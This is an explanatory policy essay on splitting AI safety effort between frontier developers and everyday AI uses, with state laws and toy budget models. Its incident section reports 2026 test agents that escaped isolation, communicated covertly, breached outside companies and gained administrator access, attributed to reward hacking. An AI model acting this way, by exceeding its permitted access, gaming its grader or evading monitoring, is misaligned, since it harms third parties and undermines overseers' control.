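# Dividing AI safety effort between frontier developers and everyday uses, and whether the public supports the result

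## What is being divided, and who divides it

AI safety effort is the work governments, companies and charities do to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence causes or could cause. It ranges from testing whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon to making sure a chatbot refers a suicidal teenager to a crisis line. Nobody has the money or the specialists to do all of it well, so they have to choose. Much of that choice is how to divide effort between the few companies that build the most capable systems and the many places where people use AI every day.

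A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though the legal definition varies from law to law. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a bank, hospital, school or app maker. Making the general model is called *upstream* work, and adapting and using it is called *downstream* work. One company can do both; OpenAI, for example, trains models and offers them to the public through ChatGPT.

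*Concentrated targeting* means directing most safety effort at the few developers or deployments that look most dangerous. *Broad protection* means spreading the effort over many deployers, uses or members of the public. Concentrated targeting usually focuses on upstream developers, but a regulator that put all its inspectors onto AI in the electricity grid would also be concentrating its effort.

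### Four resources and the people who control them

Money is one of the resources being divided. Legislatures fund regulators, as well as public AI institutes that test models and research their risks, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Philanthropies make grants to researchers and advocates. AI companies pay for their own safety teams.

Expert staff time may be a tighter constraint than money. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even with unlimited money, legislators and regulators would be short of time, attention and technical competence for some years. A regulator that sends its few specialists into an AI laboratory cannot also send them into a hospital. Developers hold much of the relevant knowledge, and the public currently relies on them to find out what the newest models can do.

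Legal duties can also be considered a resource, because a legislature that imposes one directs other people's money and staff, often at little cost to the treasury. The amount of effort a duty draws then depends on which breaches regulators and prosecutors decide to pursue.

Computing power is the least familiar of the four. The chips that train and run AI models also run safety tests, monitoring and experiments on how models behave. Frontier developers control much of this capacity, so they decide internally how much goes to safety and how much to products. Public institutes and outside researchers use what they can buy or borrow.

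No single body sets the overall split. It results from hundreds of separate decisions, made by people who rarely see the whole. The closest thing to a deliberate division in the United States is a proposal from the National Governors Association, which PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported on 22 November 2026. The governors want the federal government to oversee national and international risks, and the states to govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee. At a panel that Keith (2026) described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, similarly assigned catastrophic risks to the federal government, and children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

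### Danger that never reaches a customer

Upstream risk can arise before a developer releases a model, and some of the most worrying deployments happen inside the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that uses a powerful unreleased model to trade on financial markets. They also describe a model with aims its developer did not intend, which the developer uses to build new models or oversee its own cybersecurity. Neither case involves a bank or hospital, so a rule for ordinary deployers like these would not cover it.

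In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An article in Social Europe (2026) counts the attack among the incidents that made loss of human control look less remote. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation at the time. Because an evaluation has no customers, a rule that applied only from a product's release would not have covered the attack.

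In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's frontier law, the version that preceded final passage, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. That definition excludes internal use, so the drafters covered it with separate duties. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models. It must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

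### An audit and a chatbot rule, side by side

The same Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, contains the clearest American example of concentrated targeting. Unlike the Californian and New York frontier laws, it requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), shows that the bill sent to the governor still included both the audit requirement and the internal-use provisions.

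Each year a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied. Much of what the auditor checks is whether the company followed its own safety framework. The law lists ten topics the framework must address, but the developer chooses the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, therefore describes the audits as confirming compliance with the companies' own standards. A developer with a weak framework could presumably pass by following it.

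California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, is a broad rule that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It applies to companion chatbots, which National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes as AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship across conversations. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot supplied information about suicide methods that he used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

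The main terms differ as follows, going by the Illinois General Assembly text and by the final Californian text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | Illinois: audit of frontier developers | California: children's safety on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot in California, with exceptions for some educational and workplace services; most duties bind only operators that admit children |
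| Who pays | The developer pays the auditor, and large developers share the state's administrative costs through fees | The operator pays for design changes, risk assessments and its own audits |
| Whom the rule protects | Anyone whom a catastrophe might reach | Users under 18 |
| What the public would notice | A summary and a redacted report on the developer's website | Time limits, parental controls and warnings in the app |
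| Who can go to court | The attorney general alone, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Public prosecutors, for up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; families, for actual harm |
| Start | Audits from January 2028 | Most duties from July 2027; first audits by January 2029 |

Under Adam's Law, an AI app will end a 15-year-old Sacramento user's session after an hour and the day's use after two hours, unless a parent changes the settings. The app will not send push notifications or remember earlier conversations, and it will periodically remind the child that they are dealing with an AI. If the child writes about suicide, the app must offer a crisis service. If the operator judges the threat credible and imminent, it must alert a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct route to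 a helpline. Adam's Law replaced the duties towards minors in a 2025 law, LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), under which the protection the child saw most regularly would have been a reminder every three hours to take a break.

A family in Chicago gets nothing like this from the audit. They could read the summary on a developer's website if they knew to look for it, and from 2029 the state will compile a yearly report with anonymised figures on safety incidents. The gap has more to do with the kind of harm than with how the law is drafted, because people whom an audit saves from a catastrophe will never know it. Illinois defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must have contributed by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful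 human oversight, or escaping control.

Maria Raine spoke at the signing of the chatbot bill with a photograph of her son, the Los Angeles Times reported, and OpenAI, which her family had sued, publicly supported the bill that day. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Families can enforce parts of the law themselves. The Illinois and New York frontier laws both rule out private lawsuits, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, so ordinary people have no direct part in enforcing them.

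The burden is distributed the opposite way. The audit applies to a few very rich companies, while the chatbot duties apply to operators of any size, although those with revenue under $500 million are exempt from the audit requirement until 2032. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill, a business coalition objected that the obligations were burdensome, and the American Innovators Network objected that startups would face disproportionate costs. Some adults will be inconvenienced, because an operator that does not determine users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone.

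The contrast is less clear than the table suggests. Adam's Law also includes an audit, and any full report the attorney general requests stays confidential. So one law can contain some provisions that families will notice every day and others that almost nobody will. A bill can also combine the two approaches. In Illinois, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* proposed both audits of frontier developers and child protection plans for chatbots.

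### Harm, visibility and staying power

Dividing the effort raises three questions: where the next unit of effort reduces the most harm, whether the public can see the result and connect it to the policy, and whether the arrangement has *political durability*. A rule or programme is politically durable if it keeps its force and budget after governments, majorities and lobbying change.

There is a serious case, based on harm, for concentrating on a few developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users have little ability to detect deception or hidden aims that enter a model during training, and that rules on use impose costs on a vast number of harmless activities. Their example is a Texas bill under which a company might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. But they set aside narrower systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and accept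 that some rules on use may be justified. Their argument supports aiming frontier rules at companies, but it does not establish that a dollar spent on frontier risk prevents more harm than a dollar spent on the risks of chatbots or hiring software. The article in Social Europe calls the frontier agenda "comparatively narrow", because AI that stays fully under human control can still kill civilians in war or put people out of work.

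A separate difficulty is that people who tell pollsters they favour regulation in general may not notice a particular rule or miss it when it is gone. Even Adam's Law may have this problem. It requires operators to promote their parental controls but not to mention that the legislature required those controls, so a parent may well credit the company.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frontier audit prevents 10 units of expected harm a year and a chatbot rule prevents 4. If legislators repeal the audit after three years while the chatbot rule survives for twelve, the audit prevents 30 units in total and the chatbot rule prevents 48. The chatbot rule prevents more harm overall whenever it lasts more than two and a half times as long as the audit. But someone who expects the worst frontier dangers within three years should choose the audit and worry less about how long it lasts.

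Frontier rules may not last as long, because the companies they burden are few, rich and well aware of the burden, while the general public benefits without knowing it. In New York, for example, the legislature first passed an audit requirement much like the Illinois one, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that the provision disappeared during months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. This is evidence of lobbying, but it is harder to say whether public indifference made the lobbying easier. Illinois enacted its audit requirement despite a fierce technology lobby.

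The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would use *preemption*, the displacement of state laws by federal law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, but spare rules for deployers and protections for minors. It therefore threatens audits like those in Illinois and leaves Adam's Law largely alone. Both the worry about unseen protection and the governors' division of labour, which sends national risks to Washington, would predict this, so the bill cannot settle which explanation is right. Its wording may also change. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech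 Policy Roundup*, and Trahan's outline of 19 November would let state laws stand where they protect people more than the federal one.

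## How to divide a safety budget by risk

To divide a budget by risk, a funder needs to estimate how much harm frontier developers and everyday uses would each do with no safety spending, and how fast spending reduces that harm. Incidents are the natural source for estimating the harm without spending. Several of the clearest frontier incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing their models for danger.

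### Breaches at four developers

The attack on Hugging Face in July is the best documented. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of it to an internal research model. OpenAI was measuring the model's cyber skills with weaker safeguards than it puts on its products. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but they got around both restrictions. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. During the attack, they also took control of part of an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Afterwards they gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

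Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI attributes much of it to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer did not intend. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. Most agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating. They kept going because a published paper on the test implied that the grader would also check their method, though OpenAI's version did not.

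For a budget, the timing matters more than the motive. An OpenAI team saw some of the forbidden activity in late May. In early July, security staff repaired the service that the agents were misusing, but the leaders of that response did not know the agents were communicating through it, and the tests resumed. The agents were in contact again within days. OpenAI's monitoring caught them on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A few people with time to follow up the May sighting might have prevented the whole episode, which suggests that a little more effort inside OpenAI that month would have been very valuable.

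Anthropic responded by reviewing more than 141,000 of its test runs and found three breaches, the earliest from April. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model got into the systems of three organisations, which Anthropic did not name. Two of them told Anthropic they had not noticed. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

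Google's cases became public later, although they dated from May. Its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test conducted by Irregular, an Israeli firm that examines the security of AI models. Irregular told Google at the end of July, and Google confirmed the breaches in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google said that Gemini had stopped in all three cases, that the affected companies knew, and that it had no need to tell the public because there was no damage. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse. Meta has also disclosed a case, and said that its model neither escaped a secure test environment nor carried out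 an advanced attack, ETV Bharat reports.

Several of these cases happened because Irregular's test environments, which contained fictional companies, had internet access that Irregular had not intended, so the models reached real companies instead. The Irish Times also links Irregular to the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI describes that one as an internal evaluation on its own infrastructure. Irregular says it has fixed all the problems it knows of. Repairs at a single supplier therefore lowered the risk at several developers, and work like that deserves money before almost anything else.

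The breaches did little harm. The reported damage involved unauthorised access and some private data, far below Illinois's threshold for a catastrophe of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The breaches are better evidence about probability, because controls failed at several of the best-resourced AI companies within a few months. But the count depends on which companies looked, since a company that never searches will report no breaches. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and had to encourage other laboratories to do the same.

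Such incidents also happen outside frontier developers. In October an AI security tool called ARTEX took customer data from WorkOS, an American technology company, while a security researcher was testing the tool, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The tool collected names, email addresses, telephone numbers and parts of sales and support conversations. WorkOS found out five days after the first confirmed access, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a system. The researcher then came forward and said that it had been an accident and that he had deleted the data. An audit of companies with more than $500 million in revenue would not have covered him, but it might have helped indirectly if his tool ran on one of those companies' models and the audit had improved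 that model's safeguards.

### Counting everyday harm

The everyday side includes fraud with cloned voices or machine-written messages, deepfakes, chatbots that harm children, and faulty automated decisions about jobs, loans or benefits. These harms are individually smaller and much more common, but each kind is hard to count for a different reason.

Harms from everyday uses of AI are hard to count. A person who loses money to a fraudster may be too embarrassed to report it, and usually cannot tell whether AI wrote the message. Someone whose face appears in a deepfake may not know that it exists. A rejected job applicant cannot tell from the email whether software or a person made the decision. When a child is harmed after using a chatbot, the harm may be known but its cause disputed. For example, anyone compiling a count has to decide whether to include Adam Raine's death before a court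 has ruled on his parents' claims.

Estimates of harm depend heavily on these assumptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police record 1,000 frauds with an average loss of $2,000. If one victim in ten reports the crime, and half of the frauds would not have happened without AI, then AI caused losses of $10 million. If only one victim in fifty reports it, AI caused losses of $50 million.

Incident databases can also list the same event more than once. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that classifies news stories as AI incidents or hazards. It lists Anthropic's three breaches at least twice, in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), both with AI-written summaries. The number of entries therefore doesn't measure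 the number of events, and a novel event will attract more entries than a routine one. A model that breaks into a company makes news around the world, whereas a voice-cloning fraud like thousands before it probably gets no coverage.

A funder therefore can't take the two baselines directly from incident counts. Reports probably undercount everyday harm. Expected frontier harm may also be much larger than recorded harm, because most of it lies in events that have not happened. A year without a catastrophe would be unsurprising whether the annual chance were 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000.

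### How long the risk stays with a few firms

Concentrating safety effort on a few companies works best while only those companies have the dangerous capability. *Open-weight models* limit how long that lasts. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. Inspectors cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

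OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to soon match the capabilities behind the July breach. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the problem as industry-wide, but it is hard to dispute that other models are catching up. The right budget depends on the lag between a capability's first appearance at a frontier developer and its arrival in an open-weight model.

The Illinois audit, for example, begins eighteen months after the governor signed the law. If the lag is shorter than that, anything the most capable models could do when the law was signed will be freely downloadable before the audit begins. The audit would still be useful for models that are new in 2028, but it could no longer keep the capabilities that prompted it from spreading. The money for dealing with those capabilities would have to go to the people who might be attacked.

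A single lag estimate won't work for every danger, either. Open-weight models could be close behind frontier models in cyberattacks, where anyone can practise on a computer, and further behind in biology, where the useful data and expertise are harder to get. A lag measured on cyber tasks should therefore guide only the cyber budget. Some frontier risk never moves downstream, because it arises inside the developer before any release, as in the July breach.

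### Spending until the last unit does equal good

Suppose a funder does have estimates of harm. The funder should then divide the money so that the last unit of spending in each place reduces expected harm by the same amount. *Expected harm* is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The *marginal risk reduction* is the expected harm that the next unit of spending would avoid. If a unit would avoid 5 in one place and 3 in another, moving it from the second to the first avoids 2 more, and the funder should keep moving units until no such gain remains.

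The rule relies on diminishing returns. A company's first safety engineer fixes the worst problems and the fiftieth fixes subtler ones, so the benefit of each extra dollar falls as spending rises. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) make the same assumption when modeling how a government should defend against both, and they call it crucial to their analysis.

An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Without any spending, frontier developers would cause 600 units of expected harm and broad uses 300. The funder has 100 units of effort, of which *f* goes to the frontier and *b* to broad uses. In both places harm falls exponentially, so the total that remains is

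600 × exp(−*f*/40) + 300 × exp(−*b*/40), with *f* + *b* = 100.

Under this formula, about 28 units of effort halve the harm in either place. The first unit prevents about 15 units of harm at the frontier (600/40) and 7.5 in broad uses (300/40), so the funder starts at the frontier. After 28 units, frontier harm has fallen from 600 to 300, the same as in broad uses, and the funder should divide the other 72 units equally. The frontier then gets 64 units in total and broad uses get 36. Each side ends with about 122 of harm remaining, or 243 in total, and another unit of effort would prevent about 3 on either side.

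Now suppose that frontier harm starts at 6,000. Bringing it down to 300 would take about 120 units of effort, and the funder has only 100. All 100 should go to the frontier, because even the last unit there reduces harm by about 12, while the first unit in broad uses would reduce it by 7.5.

| Frontier / broad uses | Harm left if the frontier starts at 600 | Harm left if the frontier starts at 6,000 |
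|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 349 | 793 |
| 90 / 10 | 297 | 866 |
| 64 / 36 | 243 | 1,333 |
| 50 / 50 | 258 | 1,805 |
| 0 / 100 | 625 | 6,025 |

In the first case, an even split gives a total of 258, only slightly worse than the best split's 243. A funder who believes the two sides are roughly comparable therefore doesn't need precise proportions, and the serious error is to neglect one side altogether. In the second case, setting aside even 10 units for everyday uses raises the total from 793 to 866, though a politician might still want to do so for the sake of fairness or public support.

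With a budget of 100 units, the best split puts everything at the frontier once the frontier baseline is about twelve times the baseline for broad uses. That threshold rises with the budget. With 200 units and the same baselines of 6,000 and 300, the best split is about 160 units at the frontier and 40 in broad uses, because each additional unit at the frontier reduces risk by less than the one before. Someone who wants every unit at the frontier today could therefore consistently want a broader programme once the budget has doubled.

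Underestimating the figure does more harm than overestimating it. A funder who plans for 600 when the true figure is 6,000 causes about 540 more units of harm than necessary, compared with 106 for the reverse mistake. If the two figures seem equally likely, the best split is about 98 to 2. This is an argument for leaning towards the frontier under uncertainty, but it depends on 6,000 being plausible, which a critic of the frontier agenda would dispute.

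### How well the effort works

So far we have assumed that a unit of effort is equally effective on both sides. Suppose instead that frontier work is half as effective, so that halving the harm takes 55 units instead of 28. In the first case, the best split becomes 67 units for the frontier and 33 for everyday uses, which gives the frontier slightly more than before. Each unit there achieves less at first, but the returns also fall more slowly, so it is worth spending more units there. In the second case, with a baseline of 6,000, the whole budget should still go to the frontier as long as all 100 units would cut frontier harm by about 14% or more.

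There is little evidence on how well safety measures work. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures that developers of large models could take. Depending on the type of risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62% to 87% agreed that outside audits before a model's release would be. These opinions are two years old, and most of the experts were academics or worked at non-profit organisations, with under 8% from industry. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it, which rules out most of the reasons a measure might fall short. The ratings don't show how much an extra dollar spent on a measure would achieve,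 since experts who all agree that audits work might still think a second audit of the same company would be a waste.

Testing before release is one of the measures that experts in the survey liked best, but it caused the 2026 breaches, which the survey could hardly have taken into account. More money for tests would have paid for more test runs, and perhaps led to more breaches, unless some of it had gone to isolating the tests. The incidents do support the experts' preference for reporting. Anthropic found its breaches because OpenAI had disclosed one, and Irregular told Google about the May breaches only after it learned of the attack on Hugging Face.

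Some effort at the frontier also protects everyday users. If a developer trains its model to refuse requests for fake intimate images, every app built on that model benefits. Most of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues expected outside audits of models to help against harmful bias and discrimination, as well as against risks involving weapons and critical infrastructure. Suppose each unit spent at the frontier does a quarter as much good in broad uses as a unit spent directly on those uses. In the first case, the frontier's best share of the budget then rises from 64% to about 80%, and total harm falls from 243 to 192. Work on everyday uses can also help more widely, as when a hospital reports a fault that the developer then corrects for everyone, but this depends on somebody reporting the fault.

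### Start-up costs

The smooth curves also assume that the first unit does the most good, when often it does none. For example, a regulator that wants to inspect automated hiring has to recruit people, write guidance and find the employers before it can correct any decisions. Zhuang and Bier acknowledge that defences may need a minimum investment before they become cost-effective, in which case their assumption of diminishing returns would not hold throughout.

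If broad protection in the first case costs 20 units to set up, the best plan is to pay the 20 and divide the remaining 80, with 54 going to the frontier and 26 to protection in broad uses. This leaves harm at 312, compared with 349 if the funder ignores broad uses. If set-up costs 30 units, the best plan that includes broad uses leaves harm at 354, so the funder should drop them entirely. The best budget for broad protection, including set-up, falls from nearly half of the total to nothing when the set-up cost reaches around 29 units.

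This is a reason to avoid token programmes. If a legislature gives a consumer agency three AI specialists for a whole country, the money may all go on set-up. It would do better to fund the agency properly, give the three specialists to an agency that already inspects the same firms, or spend the money elsewhere. Frontier work has set-up costs too, such as secure computers and staff who understand the newest models. But the United States has five to ten frontier companies to oversee, so that spending addresses a large share of the problem.

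### Losses outside the record

Expected harm is an average, so a rare but enormous loss can dominate it. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the frontier baseline is 600 and a 1% chance that it is about 540,000. The average is then about 6,000, and the whole budget should go to the frontier. If the chance of the enormous loss is 0.1%, the average falls to about 1,140, and the best split is roughly 77% for the frontier and 23% for everyday uses. Nearly a quarter of the budget depends on whether the probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and no record of past incidents can show which is correct.

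People who favour concentration tend to accept this and argue about the small probability. Their opponents can reply that it is a bad method to commit the whole budget based on one unverifiable number, whatever the number. I'm inclined to think both sides have a point, but that this reply proves less than it seems to.

Any split implies an estimate of the probability, even if no one has written it down. A funder who chooses 77 to 23 is acting as if the probability were about 1 in 1,000.

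The division also depends on attitudes to risk. Using the average means treating a single loss of 540,000 as being as bad as 540,000 separate losses of 1. Many people would think the single loss worse, because a society can keep functioning and recover from scattered harm, and they should put more into the frontier than the average implies. Others would give less weight to a speculative harm than to one that is injuring people now.

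Uncertainty can also justify spending on research. A study that established whether frontier harm was closer to 600 or 6,000 units would be worth a good part of the budget, since choosing the wrong plan can lead to more than 500 extra units of harm. Incident reporting, surveys of fraud victims and tests of open-weight models all help reduce this uncertainty, and they cost little compared with the programmes they would redirect.

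### Risk that moves

Fraudsters seek out the least protected benefits claimants, unlike faults in a benefits system, which aren't aimed at anyone. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, studied how a defender should divide scarce resources against an opponent who chooses where to strike. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, examined the case where the defender commits resources first and the attacker then picks a site. This resembles AI policy, where the rules and budgets are public and criminals can plan around them.

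Powell's 2007 framework covers four settings, and each has a fairly close parallel in AI:

- The sites are independent, so guarding one does nothing for the others. A bank that improves its own checks on callers protects its own customers.
- The defender can also pay for border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations that protect every site if they succeed. Breaking up a fraud ring is an example, as is fixing a flaw in software that thousands of firms use.
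- The threat is partly deliberate and partly not, as with bioterrorism and natural epidemics. A chatbot can give dangerous advice because someone manipulated it or because it made a mistake.
- The defender does not know which targets the attacker prefers.

A funder guarding against accidents should equalise the benefit of the last unit spent on each side. If a single attacker can choose which side to hit, the funder should equalise the remaining harm instead. In the invented example where frontier work is half as effective, the best split against accidents was 67 to 33, which leaves 261 of harm at the frontier and 130 in broad uses. If those figures represent what the attacker could do on each side, the attacker picks the frontier and causes 261 of harm. The funder should therefore move money to the frontier until the attacker could do equal harm on either side, which happens at about 85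 to 15, with 207 on each.

An open-weight model adds a target that no developer's safety team can guard. If an attacker could do 250 in damage with one, reducing the possible damage from the other two targets below 250 doesn't help, because the attacker will switch to the open-weight model. Getting both down to 250 takes about 77 of the 100 units in the budget. Spending the other 23 on the same two targets would achieve nothing against this attacker, so they should go to defences that work whichever model the attacker uses, such as better fraud checks at banks or faster repairs to vulnerable software. Powell's second setting therefore favours some spending far from the frontier, even for someone who worries mainly about frontier capabilities.

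Displacement is not automatic. Zhuang and Bier show that more defence can lead an attacker to try harder, to make up for the lower chance of success, or to give up because attacking is no longer worthwhile. They report that uncertainty about what the attacker wants leads the defender to hedge somewhat but does not radically change the solution. They also warn that their model offers qualitative insight and that the numbers it needs are often hard to estimate. Both cautions apply even more strongly to the example here. Companies also respond to one another's safety duties, which can strengthen or weaken these effects.

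The agents in the July breach don't fit neatly into either category. They did not set out to harm Hugging Face, but they found new routes after OpenAI closed the old ones. A safety team that budgets for such agents as if they were faulty machines, which stay fixed once repaired, will probably spend too little on monitoring.

### Many people at small risk

The strongest argument for spreading safety effort broadly comes from public health. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) distinguishes a "high-risk" approach, which protects the people most likely to fall ill, from a population approach, which tries to lower everyone's risk. Rose's *prevention paradox* is that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. For example, 1,000 people who each have a 1 in 10 chance of an illness will produce about 100 cases, while 200,000 people who each have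 a 1 in 400 chance will produce about 500. A programme that treats only the first group will miss about 500 of the 600 cases, even if it works perfectly.

Harm to children from chatbots could follow this pattern. A few users are in acute danger, and the crisis referrals in Adam's Law are meant for them. Millions of others may lose a little sleep or spend a little less time with friends, and the law's daily time limits apply to all of them. Nobody yet has the data to tell which provision does more good, but it would be wrong to assume that the acute cases account for most of the harm.

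The paradox also matters for public support, because a measure can help a population greatly while offering little to each person in it. If a programme halves the risk in the larger group, it prevents 250 cases. But only 1 person in 800 benefits, and nobody can tell which one, so the public may not notice the protection.

Rose's population approach can also mean spending on a few developers rather than many deployers. In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot gives the example of villages with unclean water, where comparing families within a village leads to advice about boiling water, but comparing villages leads to engineering a clean supply. A general-purpose model is in some ways like the water supply. Every app built on it may inherit its flaws, and the remedy lies with the handful of developers who build such models. These flaws are also easy to overlook. Marmot notes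 that if everyone in a population had smoked the same amount, a study of individuals would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Likewise, a regulator that compares ten hiring tools built on the same biased model may find no difference between them and conclude that nothing is wrong.

Rose thought that the two approaches were "not usually in competition", although discovering and controlling the causes of incidence should come first. Doyle, Furey and Flowers (2006) revisited his paper twenty years later in *Sick individuals and sick populations* and concluded that public health needs both. They add that individual approaches have given the most deprived communities only limited protection. AI rules that rely on people to find and change their own settings may have the same weakness. But under a fixed budget, the two approaches compete for money even where their effects complement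 each other.

Rose's argument fails for a single catastrophe. It adds up separate cases, so a large group at low individual risk can account for more of them than a small group at high risk. But a catastrophe needs somebody capable of causing it. Suppose that five developers each have a 1% chance of causing one in a given year, which makes about 5% in total. A hundred thousand dentists and shopkeepers with scheduling software have no chance of causing one, so they add nothing to that total. The number of potential victims doesn't help to divide the budget either, because they all face the same event, and effort at its source protects all of them.

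The argument holds again once the capability spreads. Suppose 10,000 people run open-weight models that give each of them a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. Each person's risk would look too small to justify an inspection, but the combined chance is nearly 10%, about twice that of the five developers.

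## Which firms and uses a safety law covers

None of the three American frontier laws would apply to somebody who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. Each law has a *coverage threshold*, the legal test for who must comply, and each sets it to cover companies that train very large models. A legislature can base the threshold on a property of the model, usually the amount of computation used to train it; on a property of the company, such as revenue or research spending; or on a list of sensitive uses, such as lending or school admissions.

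### The same threshold in three states

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, classifies developers by the computing used to train their models and by their revenue. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which are single calculations such as multiplications. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, that total includes any later fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding good results. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

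Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $40 million a year. It must publish a short report with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. If its revenue passes $500 million, it must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Two companies with identical models can therefore have different duties. As in Illinois, the developer largely sets its own standards, and a California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill set no standards for the disclosures.

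New York's RAISE Act originally applied only to models whose training computation also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the act also covered *distilled* models, which are smaller models that learn from a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording, which Illinois's SB 315 also uses. The three laws now differ mainly in their duties and penalties, some of which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares.

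| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation; anonymous channel | No provisions | Anonymous channel with monthly updates; access to a state hotline |
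| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

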